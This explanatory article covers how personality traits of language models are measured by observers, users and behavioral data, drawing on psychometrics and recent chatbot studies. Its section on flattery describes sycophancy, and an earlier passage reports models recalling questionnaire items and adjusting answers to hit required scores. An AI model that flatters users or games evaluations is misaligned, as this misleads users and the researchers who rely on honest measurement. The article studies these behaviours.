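# Observer ratings and behavioral measures of personality traits in language models

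## What it means to judge a trait from outside

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text how to produce more of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their users often describe them as they would colleagues, as cautious, wordy or quick to push back. Researchers have tried to turn these impressions into measurements of personality traits. Most have given a model a questionnaire written for people and scored its answers. Others measure traits from outside. They have people or other models rate the text a model has written, count its words with software, interview it, or record what it chooses or does. Psychologists developed most of these methods by studying people, along with ways to tell good measurements from bad ones.

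### Traits, items and correlations

A trait is a tendency to behave in a certain way that recurs across occasions and distinguishes one individual or model from another. One curt reply is not enough to call a model curt, and writing grammatical sentences is not a trait because every model does it. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps by running code, searching files or using other tools.

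Personality researchers most often use five broad traits, the Big Five: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (orderliness and dependability), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth) and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and distress). Some score neuroticism in reverse and call it emotional stability.

A questionnaire measures each trait with a set of short statements, called items. Huang and Hadfi (2025) used a standard list of 50 in *Beyond Self-Reports*, including "being the life of the party" and "sympathize with others' feelings". The respondent rates each item from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate), and a trait's score is the average rating of its items. An observer can use the same list to rate how well each statement fits somebody else.

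Researchers compare two sets of scores with a correlation, written *r*. It ranges from −1, where one score falls at a constant rate as the other rises, through 0, where the two have no straight-line relation, to +1, where both rise together at a constant rate. Most correlations in personality research are modest. *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a textbook chapter by the psychologist David Funder (W. W. Norton), illustrates a modest one with 200 people, half of whom judge themselves high on a trait and half low. If other people's judgments correlate .30 with these self-judgments, the others will put 65 of the 100 self-described highs in the high group, compared with 50 by guessing.

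### Four kinds of evidence

In *Personality Data*, another chapter of the W. W. Norton textbook, Funder sorts evidence about personality into four kinds. Zhao and colleagues apply the scheme to AI agents.

| Evidence | Example for a person | Example for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | She rates her own dominance from 1 to 9 | The model marks how well "being the life of the party" describes it |
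| Informant report, or observer rating | Two acquaintances rate her dominance | People, or another model, read its dialogues and rate its agreeableness |
| Observed behavior, or behavioral measure | A pocket recorder samples 30 seconds of sound every 12.5 minutes, and assistants note when she is talking or laughing | Researchers compute how often an agent takes a given kind of action |
| Life outcomes | Her grades, jobs and hospital stays | No close counterpart |

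The last row is hard to apply to a model, which has no health, marriage or salary. Its test results and number of users are public facts, but they depend on its abilities, its price and its maker's marketing at least as much as on anything like character. Funder faces a milder version of this problem with people, since even conscientious people can lose their jobs in a recession.

The other rows also carry over imperfectly. A person who fills in a questionnaire can draw on years of memories and on feelings that no one else sees, which is the main reason to ask. A model usually begins a conversation with no record of earlier ones, so its answer comes from its training and from the prompt (the text it receives). Observers of people often know them from many settings, while a model judge (a language model instructed to rate another model's text) may have only a few pages to go on. Behavioral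 measures yield only numbers that someone has to interpret, even though behavior looks like the most objective evidence. Funder points out that researchers know long phone calls go with extraversion only because call records correlate with ratings by the callers and their acquaintances. Some cases are mixed, as when people tell a researcher what they would do if a neighbor's house caught fire, which may differ from what they would really do.

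Self-report is easy to collect, and most studies of AI agents have relied on it, but several findings made researchers doubt it. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, cites earlier work in which paraphrasing a question or reordering the answer options changed models' answers. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) gave models a 21-question depression inventory, then reversed the answer options and converted the scores back to the original scale. The scores of GPT-4o mini and a Llama model fell far enough to change the severity category, while a Qwen model's rose slightly. In *CAPE* (2025), grouping the questions by trait changed the profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B, but not those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that GPT-4,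 Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM 2 leaned towards socially desirable answers, and that GPT-4 did so more when a prompt contained more questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five questions with over 90% accuracy. Later models are also familiar with published tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four inventories and found that models could recall items and scoring rules, and could adjust their answers to reach a required score. One remedy, tried in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), is to have the model choose between statements about different traits that sound equally flattering.

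### Reliability

Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when it is repeated or when different raters apply it. Zhao and colleagues check repeatability using an agent's trajectories, which are step-by-step records of its reasoning, messages and tool use on individual tasks. They randomly split the trajectories into two halves and correlate the averages of the halves across models and tasks. A low correlation means that a few odd runs are driving the averages.

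For agreement between raters, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation. Suppose several people rate the warmth of many texts. Their scores vary partly because the texts differ and partly because people disagree about the same text. The intraclass correlation is the share that comes from the texts:

ICC = variance between texts ÷ (variance between texts + variance within texts)

Suppose differences between texts contribute a variance of 0.3 and disagreement over the same text contributes 0.7. The intraclass correlation is then .30. A value of 1 means the raters agree perfectly, while a value near 0 means a score depends on who gave it and hardly at all on the text. Zhao and colleagues apply the same formula to models instead of texts, to find what share of the variation in a behavior depends on which model produced it.

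Single raters of personality do not agree very well. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, pooled 263 samples with 44,178 people in all, and found average single-rater reliabilities between .32 and .43 for the Big Five. Contreras reports intraclass correlations of .18 to .43 for people who rated text by language models. The cure is to average. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

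*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

so that five raters with a reliability of .45 reach .80 together, and ten are enough if each has only .30. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Averaging does nothing about a bias that all of them share, and model judges trained on similar text might well share some.

Researchers who judge a model's traits must also decide what should stay the same. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) explains that some researchers treat a model as one individual and check whether its answers stay consistent when the test changes slightly. Others treat it as a population, with many different prompts standing in for many respondents. A model could do well on one of these checks and badly on the other.

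### Convergent and discriminant validity

A measure can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, put reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Agreement between different methods is called convergent validity. A test also needs discriminant validity, which means that measures of traits that are supposed to differ should correlate weakly. If scores for "honesty" rise and fall with scores for "courtesy", the test may be picking up a general good impression.

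Both kinds are hard to judge from a single correlation, because every score mixes the trait with the method used to measure it. To address this, Campbell and Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod comparison, in which researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and look at all the correlations together. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a group of models has scores for extraversion and conscientiousness from both a questionnaire and observers.

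| Invented correlation between | The measures work | The method drives the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion by questionnaire and by observers | .60 | .20 |
| Conscientiousness by questionnaire and by observers | .55 | .15 |
| Extraversion and conscientiousness, both by questionnaire | .25 | .70 |
| Extraversion and conscientiousness, both by observers | .20 | .65 |
| Extraversion by questionnaire, conscientiousness by observers | .10 | .18 |
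| Conscientiousness by questionnaire, extraversion by observers | .12 | .16 |

The correlations in the top two rows, where the trait is the same and the method differs, should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. They should also be higher than those in the bottom two rows, where both trait and method differ, and those in the middle rows, where different traits share a method. The left-hand column meets all three criteria. In the right-hand column, though, models' extraversion scores correlate strongly with their conscientiousness scores from the same questionnaire (.70) but only weakly with observers' ratings of their extraversion (.20). Some models may have marked every flattering statement higher, and some observers may have given high marks on everything to a model they liked, which psychologists call a halo effect. Campbell and Fiske add a further criterion, that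 the traits relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, but checking it requires at least three traits.

The right-hand column is realistic. Campbell and Fiske reprint a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another and also took a word-association test for the same traits. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with peer ratings of honesty, but only .13 with the association test for courtesy. The peer ratings had reliabilities of .74 to .89, so anyone who looked at them alone would have had little reason to doubt them.

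### How far people agree about one another

People's self-ratings partly agree with other people's ratings of them. In Connelly and Ones's pooled data, a single observer's rating correlates with the self-rating at .41 for extraversion, .37 for conscientiousness, .34 for both openness and emotional stability, and .29 for agreeableness. But Contreras found that the self-reports of 25 language models barely track human ratings.

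Funder's 1995 realistic accuracy model, on which Connelly and Ones build, explains why some traits are easier to judge than others. The person must do something that expresses the trait, and the observer must be in a position to perceive it, notice it, and interpret it correctly. Extraversion is easy to judge because talkative people talk in front of others. People mostly keep worry to themselves, so family members' ratings of emotional stability correlate .43 with self-ratings and strangers' only .08, a much wider gap than for extraversion (.48 and .22). For agreeableness, the difficulty seems to be interpretation, because how kind someone looks depends partly on how much the observer likes them.

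Among strangers, those who saw only text or electronic messages agreed with one another least, with reliabilities from .09 for emotional stability to .23 for extraversion. Strangers who saw and heard natural behavior reached .29 to .50. This is relevant to language models because text is nearly all that most of their observers see, but the comparison is loose. The text figures rest on three or four samples each, and a chatbot's text is a fuller record of what it does than an email is of what a person does.

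When self-ratings and observer ratings disagree, neither is always more accurate. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed that people judge themselves better on traits that are hard to observe, such as neuroticism, and that others judge better on traits seen as clearly good or bad, such as intellect. Vazire tested this on 165 people, each rated by four friends and up to four strangers. In Connelly and Ones's analysis, others' ratings of conscientiousness predicted performance better than self-ratings did. They correlated .29 with job performance, against .20 for self-ratings, and .41 with academic achievement, against .18 or .25 for self-ratings, depending on which earlier review is used for comparison. The observer figure for job performance comes from only seven samples, and those observers knew the people mainly at work, which may explain some of their advantage. Observers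 had no such advantage in predicting the first impression a person makes on strangers.

### Assigned personas and default characters

Nobody can look up a person's true level of extraversion, but researchers can give a model a target level by assigning it a persona, which is a personality the model is prompted or trained to display. Huang and Hadfi give each of their simulated characters a level from 1 to 6 on every Big Five trait and turn the levels into adjectives, so a 2 on extraversion might become "timid, silent, unsociable". Observers rate the character from its dialogues, and the researchers can check whether the ratings rise with the assigned level.

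The target is the personality the researchers asked for, which may differ from how the model behaved. If a character meant to be timid chatters through every scene, an observer who rates it as outgoing has missed the target but described the dialogue correctly. A self-report can match the target without describing the behavior, because the instruction to be timid is still in the prompt when the model fills in the questionnaire. Even a perfect match may show only that the model can repeat what it was told.

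A default character is the way a model behaves when no persona has been assigned. Its developer's training shapes it, but there is no true score to check a rating against, so researchers have to use the tests psychologists use on people. They check whether observers agree with one another, whether observers agree with the model's self-report, and whether observers' ratings predict behavior. Success with personas is only a partial guide, because a method that can tell "timid" from "outgoing" when a prompt spells out the difference may not be able to separate two default characters that are both polite, helpful and fairly talkative.

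## How users describe the personality of voice assistants and chatbots

The Big Five came from studying the words people use to describe personality. Psychologists reasoned that people talk about how others differ, so the differences that matter most to them end up with names. In the psycholexical approach, researchers collect these words, have people rate somebody on each one, and see which ratings rise and fall together. In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert published 17,953 personality terms taken from a dictionary, and later researchers, above all Lewis Goldberg, cut the list to 339 adjectives. When psychologists analyzed lists of this kind, the words repeatedly fell into about five groups.

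Those lists describe people, so they have no word for how robotic something seems. Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2020) therefore repeated the whole procedure for voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa in *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach*.

### Collecting the words

The researchers used three methods to collect words describing the assistants. In an online survey, 135 people each gave five adjectives for one assistant. In a laboratory, 30 people had Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant each do seven small tasks, such as playing a song or telling a joke, and described each assistant in an interview immediately afterwards. Software also extracted the adjectives and adverbs from 30,000 app-store reviews, and two of the researchers kept those that could describe an assistant's personality.

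"Helpful" and "friendly" ranked highest in both the survey and the laboratory. Only 28 words appeared in all three sources (the survey, the laboratory and the reviews), while 493 appeared in just one, which suggests that a fourth source would have added many new words. "Clunky", "laggy" and "temperamental" appeared only in the reviews.

Völkel and colleagues added Goldberg's 339 adjectives, which brought the total to 870. They removed slang, difficult or ambiguous words, and words that only express approval or disapproval, such as "awesome". They also removed words that describe the assistant's effect on the user, such as "boring", but kept "bored". Merging synonyms left 349 adjectives. In the United States, 744 people rated the assistant they had used most on every adjective, using a four-point scale from "untypical" to "typical".

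### Finding which words go together

The 349 words form about 60,000 pairs, and each pair has a correlation. Factor analysis looks for a small number of unseen quantities, called factors, that could have produced these correlations. If people who find an assistant humorous also tend to find it playful, charming and cheerful, one factor may explain all four ratings.

Each word has a loading on each factor, a number that shows how closely its ratings follow that factor. When two words depend on the same single factor, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. "Humorous" had a loading of .69 and "playful" had one of .57, which implies a correlation of about .39. A computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce the whole table of correlations. The researchers name the factors and decide how many to keep, usually by a statistical rule, and Völkel and colleagues kept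 ten.

| Dimension | Some of its words | Big Five counterpart suggested by Völkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | abusive, deceitful, combative | None named |
| Dysfunctional | lazy, moody, inoperable | None named |
| Serviceable | informative, capable, user-friendly | Conscientiousness, in part |
| Unstable | nervous, grumpy, temperamental | Neuroticism, in part |
| Approachable | peaceful, gentle, respectful | Agreeableness |
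| Social-Entertaining | humorous, playful, chatty | None named |
| Social-Inclined | agreeable, willing, kind | Agreeableness |
| Social-Assisting | pragmatic, diplomatic, discreet | Agreeableness |
| Self-Conscious | assertive, creative, introspective | None; impression of independent thought |
| Artificial | synthetic, robotic, fake | None; likeness to a machine |

The Artificial dimension is the clearest addition to the Big Five. Self-Conscious is a less clear addition because it includes "creative" and "artistic", which would count towards openness in a person, and "assertive", which would count towards extraversion. Several other dimensions mix personality with how well the assistant works. For example, "moody" and "inoperable" both load on Dysfunctional. A factor shows only that certain ratings are correlated, so the Confrontational factor does not mean that many owners thought Alexa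 was cruel.

Most of the ten dimensions are clearly good or bad, and the bad ones correlate with each other (.64 for Confrontational and Unstable). Some of the ratings may therefore reflect satisfaction or annoyance with the product rather than its personality. The ten dimensions account for 49% of the variation in the ratings, and 86 of the 349 words did not clearly belong to any one dimension.

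Völkel and colleagues doubted that the personality dimensions they found would last. They had studied only assistants, and talking to one in 2020 was not much like talking to a person. They thought that agents in other roles, or with more natural conversation, might produce different dimensions.

For *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 statements about an agent's behavior and had 172 people use them to rate a film-recommendation chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The statements fell into six groups. In another experiment, 135 people used a slightly revised set of statements to rate a chatbot that helped them spot fraudulent emails, and those statements fell into seven groups. Five groups appeared in both experiments: agreeableness, service orientation, humor, artificiality, and Machiavellianism, the researchers' name for a tendency to manipulate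 and control. Extraversion did not form its own group in either experiment.

Users' descriptions of newer systems thus still show traits similar to Serviceable and Artificial. However, the test favored this result, because Dregger and colleagues had based their statements for those two traits partly on the 2020 adjectives. Their samples were also small for so many statements. They also gave the users in the email experiment a standard Big Five questionnaire, but its reliability was poor and its items did not form interpretable groups.

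### Five hundred chatbots and their users

Most experiments with chatbots still use the Big Five, whose traits are easy to write into a prompt. In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) used these traits to test whether a chatbot's answers about its own personality match its users' impressions.

The researchers built 500 chatbots on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Each prompt used five adjectives, such as "extremely kind" and "extremely honest" for high agreeableness, to push one Big Five trait to an extreme. Ten sets of adjectives for each end of each trait made 100 personas. Each persona did five jobs: interviewing a job applicant, helping with problems in public service, comforting someone, planning a trip and teaching a topic.

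Each chatbot filled in three Big Five questionnaires, with 15, 60 and 120 items. A different person then talked to each chatbot, rated its personality on the 15-item questionnaire, and rated the quality of the interaction on a separate one.

The three self-reports agreed closely, with an average correlation of .85. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, this agreement is closer to reliability than validity because all three used the same method. The self-reports agreed much less with users. The last column gives Connelly and Ones's figures for people, with emotional stability in place of neuroticism.

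| Trait | Chatbot's self-report and user's rating | Range across the five jobs | Person's self-rating and one observer's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .58 | .54 to .60 | .29 |
| Neuroticism | .33 | .13 to .49 | .34 |
| Conscientiousness | .24 | −.03 to .44 | .37 |
| Openness | .23 | .14 to .33 | .34 |
| Extraversion | .20 | .03 to .40 | .41 |

People's ratings of themselves match observers' ratings most closely on extraversion and least closely on agreeableness, but for chatbots agreeableness came first and extraversion last. The users' average ratings suggest that this is because differences in agreeableness were easier to notice. In the public-service job, users gave the agreeable chatbots 4.47 out of 5 for agreeableness and the disagreeable ones 2.07. But they rated the "extremely" introverted tutors 3.60 for extraversion, against 3.90 for the extraverted ones. A chatbot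 has to answer every message, which leaves it little room to be reserved. Rahman and Desai (2026) note in *Vibe Check* that designers of older, scripted chatbots also struggled to make one seem introverted through text alone. Unlike the users, the chatbots had the personality adjectives in their prompts when they filled in the questionnaires.

The design probably lowered the correlations as well. Each prompt set a single trait, so on any given trait 400 of the 500 chatbots had no target level. Each chatbot also had only one rater. Suppose that a single user's rating has a reliability of .30, which is within Contreras's range for human raters, and that a self-report has one of .85. Even if both measured exactly the same trait, their expected correlation would be only

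√(.30 × .85) ≈ .50

Dividing by this ceiling would raise the four weaker correlations to between .40 and .65. The correlation for agreeableness is already above the ceiling, so users must judge that trait with a reliability above .30. Nobody can check the true figures because no two users rated the same chatbot. Contreras's results show that the low agreement is not limited to GPT-4o.

Zou and colleagues also compared the chatbots' self-reported traits and the traits users perceived with the quality of the interaction. In travel planning, quality correlated .76 with perceived conscientiousness and .71 with perceived agreeableness. In teaching, the correlations were only .24 and .14. No self-reported trait correlated with quality beyond ±.17 in any job. The researchers conclude that self-reports are a poor guide for designing chatbots, and these numbers support them. They are weaker evidence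 that users judge personality well, because the same person rated both personality and quality within minutes, and a halo effect may explain part of the link.

### Flattery, pessimism and jokes

Other researchers have started from narrower traits, such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of informing them. Sycophancy is fairly easy to detect when a question has a right answer, but much harder when someone asks for advice about a marriage. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed a measure for the second situation in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. They wrote 30 items based on dictionary definitions and earlier research, then cut the list to eight over three studies with a total of 877 people. The eight items fall into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness ("Showed excessive flattery") and excitement ("Was enthusiastic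 about the conversation").

Each rater read one conversation between a chatbot and somebody else. In the second and third studies, the researchers had instructed some chatbots to agree with and flatter the user, and others to challenge the user. Raters gave the flattering chatbots an average of 4.09 out of 5 in one study and 3.94 in the other, compared with 2.70 and 2.92 for the chatbots that challenged the user. These differences are very large, at about 2.3 and 1.6 standard deviations (a measure of how far scores typically fall from their average).

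Chatbots with higher sycophancy scores seemed more agreeable (correlations of .47 and .26) and more empathetic (.32 and .24). A high agreeableness rating can therefore reflect either kindness or fawning. Readers trusted obsequious chatbots less (−.26 and −.34) and excited ones more (.24 and .25). Because sycophancy includes both traits, these opposite effects left it with almost no overall relation to trust.

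Rehani and colleagues then gave the eight items to three model judges, GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rated 838 conversations. The judges separated flatterers from challengers even more sharply than people had, and the researchers conclude that automated raters can do the same work. The excitement scores are a reason for caution, though, because they too look like the result of a halo effect. Human readers rated the flatterers only about 0.4 points more excited than the challengers, while the models rated them about two points more excited.

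Rehani and colleagues point out that people may be slower to notice flattery when they are its target. Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, did study people who talked to the chatbot themselves. Their 360 participants each spent three minutes with one of eight GPT-4o chatbots that asked for donations to an invented wildlife charity. The prompts made each chatbot optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional.

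In a separate check, 193 people talked to the same chatbots and tried to identify these traits. They were right about optimism or pessimism 89% of the time, about reasoning 74% and about authority 59%. Only about a quarter recognized submissiveness in an optimistic chatbot, perhaps because optimism sounds confident. The chatbots' wording may also have made submissiveness hard to recognize. Genç and colleagues counted words and found that the submissive chatbots used "I" and "me" more often but otherwise hardly differed from the authoritative ones.

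Users rated pessimistic chatbots as slightly less trustworthy and less competent. Donations did not differ significantly among the eight versions, although pessimistic chatbots drew slightly more money, a difference of borderline significance. Users' impressions predicted donations better than the assigned traits did. Out of a virtual €10, users gave about €0.97 more for each extra point of trust and €0.92 more for each extra point of competence. However, they rated the chatbot after choosing how much to give, so some may have adjusted their opinion to fit their donation.

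In the film experiment, Dregger and colleagues compared chatbots using three kinds of humor with a serious chatbot and with unmodified GPT-4o. Users easily recognized aggressive humor, rating it 4.00 in the version designed for it and at most 2.29 in the others. They were less satisfied with that version (2.77) than with unmodified GPT-4o (3.68), and friendly jokes did not raise satisfaction (3.51). In another experiment, 88 people watched a video of a chatbot handling a parcel return. Their willingness to recommend it averaged 2.14 out of 10 when its manner was unhelpful and 9.31 when it was very helpful.

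The versions without a persona suggest what GPT-4o's default character is like. Users found plain GPT-4o about as humorless as the version instructed to be serious, and viewers of the video found it about as helpful as the version scripted to be very helpful. An experiment with only assigned personas could not show this, and Dregger and colleagues criticize earlier studies for not including a version without a persona.

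### What a user's impression measures

Changing the prompt changed the ratings in all these experiments, so the text clearly matters, but with a voice assistant the sound matters too. Völkel and colleagues cite earlier research in which poor vocal quality made assistants seem artificial or robotic. Rahman and Desai describe an early experiment in which extraverted users preferred an extraverted voice, though the effect was weaker with text. The 2020 ratings reflect a mix of voice, wording, speed and software faults, and nobody can separate their effects afterwards. Chatbot studies avoid the effect of voice by using only text, so their results may not carry over to a model that speaks.

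The effect of expectations is easier to isolate. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six GPT and Claude models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Participants first saw a page that described their model accurately, as a better model or as a worse one. They then used the model for three tasks: prompting for an image, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms.

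Before using the model, people who expected a better one than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who expected a worse one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after they used the model but did not close. The quality of their finished work depended on which model they had, not on what they had read. That quality did not predict how their impressions changed. Impressions improved when the model met expectations (standardized effects of .47 and .50 on two scales) and when people came to feel more capable of working with it (.47 and .36). The scales covered usefulness, ease of use and intelligence, so the results apply to personality only by analogy. The experiment did not test ratings of warmth or conscientiousness, though advertising could well affect them just as much.

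What people had read also changed how they wrote to the model. On the acronym task, those who expected a strong model sent many short commands, while those who expected a weak one wrote longer, more collaborative messages. Users who rate a chatbot are therefore judging a conversation they helped to produce.

Ratings also depend on the user's own personality. Rahman and Desai had 150 people plan a trip with a chatbot that expressed all five traits weakly, moderately or strongly. The moderate version did best overall. It scored higher than the weak one on all six measures, including trust and enjoyment, and higher than the strong one on perceived intelligence and likeability. Ratings were also higher when the chatbot's traits were closer to the user's own. These two results may partly overlap, because most people score near the middle on most traits and so resemble a moderate chatbot. Two users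 can therefore rate the same chatbot differently even if both perceive its personality accurately.

Morabito and colleagues recommend either hiding a model's name from raters or measuring raters' expectations and adjusting for them. Neither step removes the user's influence on the conversation itself. Researchers can remove that influence by showing many people the same finished text, but they then lose whatever only the person in the conversation would notice.

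## Human readers judging stories and dialogues written by models

When many people read the same finished text, researchers can compare their judgments directly. *PersonaLLM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to test whether readers can recognize a personality that a prompt assigned to a model.

### Thirty-two characters

The researchers used the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each prompt, they told the model that it was a character, for example one "who is introverted, antagonistic, conscientious, emotionally stable, and open to experience". They created ten personas for each of the 32 combinations of high and low Big Five traits, or 320 personas per model. Each persona filled in a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and then wrote an 800-word personal story, which it was instructed to write without explicitly mentioning its personality traits.

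The models often did not follow that instruction. A program searched the stories for the trait words, such as "introvert" or "neurotic", and found them in 96.56% of GPT-3.5's stories and 31.87% of GPT-4's. Readers can copy such a label without judging the narrator's personality, so these stories would have made them look far more perceptive than they were. Removing the stories left only 11 by GPT-3.5, too few to cover the 32 combinations, so Jiang and colleagues continued with GPT-4 alone and kept one story for each combination.

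The filter caught only the words on its list. One story that passed it has an extraverted narrator who "thrives in the company of others", and all five readers recognized the trait. Another story describes a neighbor as "an extrovert", a word the filter should have caught.

The readers were 39 native English speakers in the United States. They scored the writer of each story from 1 to 5 on all five traits, using short descriptions of each trait. For each story, five readers knew that an AI had written it and five did not. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same stories. The table gives the percentage of correct high-or-low judgments.

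| Trait | One reader, unaware of AI | One reader, informed | Majority of five, unaware | Majority of five, informed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 68 | 60 | 84 | 72 | 66 | 97 |
| Agreeableness | 51 | 48 | 69 | 53 | 53 | 69 |
| Conscientiousness | 47 | 46 | 59 | 53 | 63 | 69 |
| Neuroticism | 41 | 39 | 59 | 41 | 47 | 56 |
| Openness | 46 | 40 | 53 | 41 | 56 | 59 |

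Extraversion was the easiest trait for readers to recognize in the stories, whereas in Zou and colleagues' study of 500 chatbots, it was the trait on which users' ratings agreed least with the chatbots' self-reports. The task probably explains the difference, because a model writing a story can choose the scene, which a chatbot usually cannot do. In the published examples, an extraverted narrator helps a band set up a concert, and an introverted one sits in a quiet apartment full of books. The scenes are less helpful for other traits. The conscientious narrator, for example, is in a library reading a book called "The Art of Solitude", which suggests introversion more than conscientiousness.

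These differences between traits did not appear in the personas' questionnaire answers. GPT-4's high and low personas scored at least four standard deviations apart on all five traits. A persona can therefore describe itself as extremely careless or anxious and still write a story in which most readers do not notice the trait.

### What chance would produce

Half of the 32 personas were high on any given trait, so random guessing would get about 16 right, and would get 22 or more right about once in 40 attempts. Among readers who did not know that an AI wrote the stories, the majority was right about extraversion in 27 stories, far more than luck would explain, and about agreeableness in 22. It was right about conscientiousness and neuroticism in 19 stories each, which guessing would equal or beat 19% of the time, and about openness in 17. Jiang and colleagues conclude that groups of readers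 can perceive all five traits, but these votes do not establish that for conscientiousness, neuroticism or openness. Even the 84% accuracy for extraversion is imprecise because there were so few stories, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 93%.

The individual ratings offer somewhat better evidence. They correlated with the personas' questionnaire scores at .64 for extraversion, .33 for agreeableness, and between .22 and .26 for the other three traits. All five correlations were statistically significant. However, the 160 ratings cover only 32 stories, so one unusual story affects five ratings.

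The 50% benchmark is also too strict for individual readers. The researchers counted a 4 or 5 as "high", a 1 or 2 as "low" and a 3 as neutral. Since no persona was neutral, a 3 was always wrong, and a reader picking numbers at random would be right only 40% of the time. Neutral ratings would also explain why individual readers were right about neuroticism 41% of the time while the majority was right 59% of the time. If every reader had chosen either "high" or "low" with 41% accuracy, the majority would normally have been right only about 33% of the time.

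Majority voting did not improve the model raters' results, because the researchers set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible and each model's five ratings were almost identical. Even so, a single GPT-4 rating matched or beat the human majority on every trait except neuroticism. GPT-4's ratings were generous, averaging about 4 for agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness and 2 for neuroticism, although half the personas were at the unflattering end of each trait. GPT-4 was also rating text that it had written, and a model may easily detect clichés it would have used itself.

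Human readers hardly agreed with one another. Jiang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Among readers who didn't know an AI had written the texts, alpha was .11 for extraversion and between −.03 and .04 for the other traits. The extraversion figure is hard to reconcile with the correlation of .64, because two ratings that each correlate .64 with the same score should correlate about .41 with each other. Perhaps the calculation treated a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement.

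Another reason may be that the stories were too similar for readers to agree on how they differed. One model had written them all in fluent prose, and readers agreed no better about how readable or likeable they were. By contrast, in *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (2024), five students rated the psychological depth of 97 stories by human writers and five models, and their alpha averaged .72.

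### Telling readers that an AI wrote the story

In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, what people had read about a model changed their ratings of its intelligence. A single fact about the author may also affect judgments of personality. Informed readers of the GPT-4 stories were less accurate than uninformed readers on all five traits. Of the 160 majority verdicts (five traits in 32 stories), 83 were correct among informed readers, compared with 104 among uninformed readers.

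Jiang and colleagues call the fall significant, but its size is uncertain. Single readers lost between one and eight percentage points, depending on the trait. The largest loss, on extraversion, has a standard error of about five points even if all the ratings were independent, so it could be due to chance. The correlation between extraversion ratings and questionnaire scores fell from .64 to .42, which is harder to attribute to chance. But each condition had only about 20 participants, so a few unusually perceptive readers in one of them would affect the results.

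Readers who knew that a model had written the stories found them less personal (3.99 out of 5, against 4.32) but about as readable, likeable and believable. Their trait ratings also varied less on every trait except neuroticism. Readers who thought the author was human speculated about the author in their comments, and one wrote, "The writer seems like he is not really fun to be around." Informed readers wrote kinder comments. They may have seen less point in deciding whether a nonexistent person was disagreeable, and may have settled for ratings near the middle.

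People who rate a chatbot normally know that it is a chatbot. The results for readers who knew a model wrote the text are therefore the better guide to how well people could judge a model from a page or two of its writing.

### Comparing two characters or scoring one

A rating from 1 to 5 requires the reader to decide how talkative somebody must be to deserve a 4, and readers set that standard differently. A simple model of a rating is

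rating = level of the trait in the text + reader's leniency + random error

A lenient reader can still tell which of two writers is more careless, because the leniency applies equally to both texts and cancels out. Such comparisons would have helped in the story experiment, where unaware readers gave the writers an average of 3.86 for conscientiousness. Half the personas were unconscientious, so many of those must have received a 3 or more.

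In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) asked readers to compare the personalities of two agents in a dialogue. The researchers gave each agent its own random level from 0 to 100 on each Big Five trait, then had the two talk for ten turns about a topic likely to bring out one of the traits, such as a stressful deadline for neuroticism. Readers saw the agents as Speaker A and Speaker B, along with a description such as "outgoing, talkative and energetic", and chose the speaker it fitted better. They answered "I don't know" 5.2% of the time, and the researchers excluded those answers from the accuracy figures.

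The study compared five ways of giving a personality to Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. Readers chose correctly between 69.9% and 78.7% of the time, depending on the method. Perfect accuracy was not possible because the target levels were random. If they are spread evenly, about 19% of pairs differ by less than ten points, and readers can do little better than guess on those.

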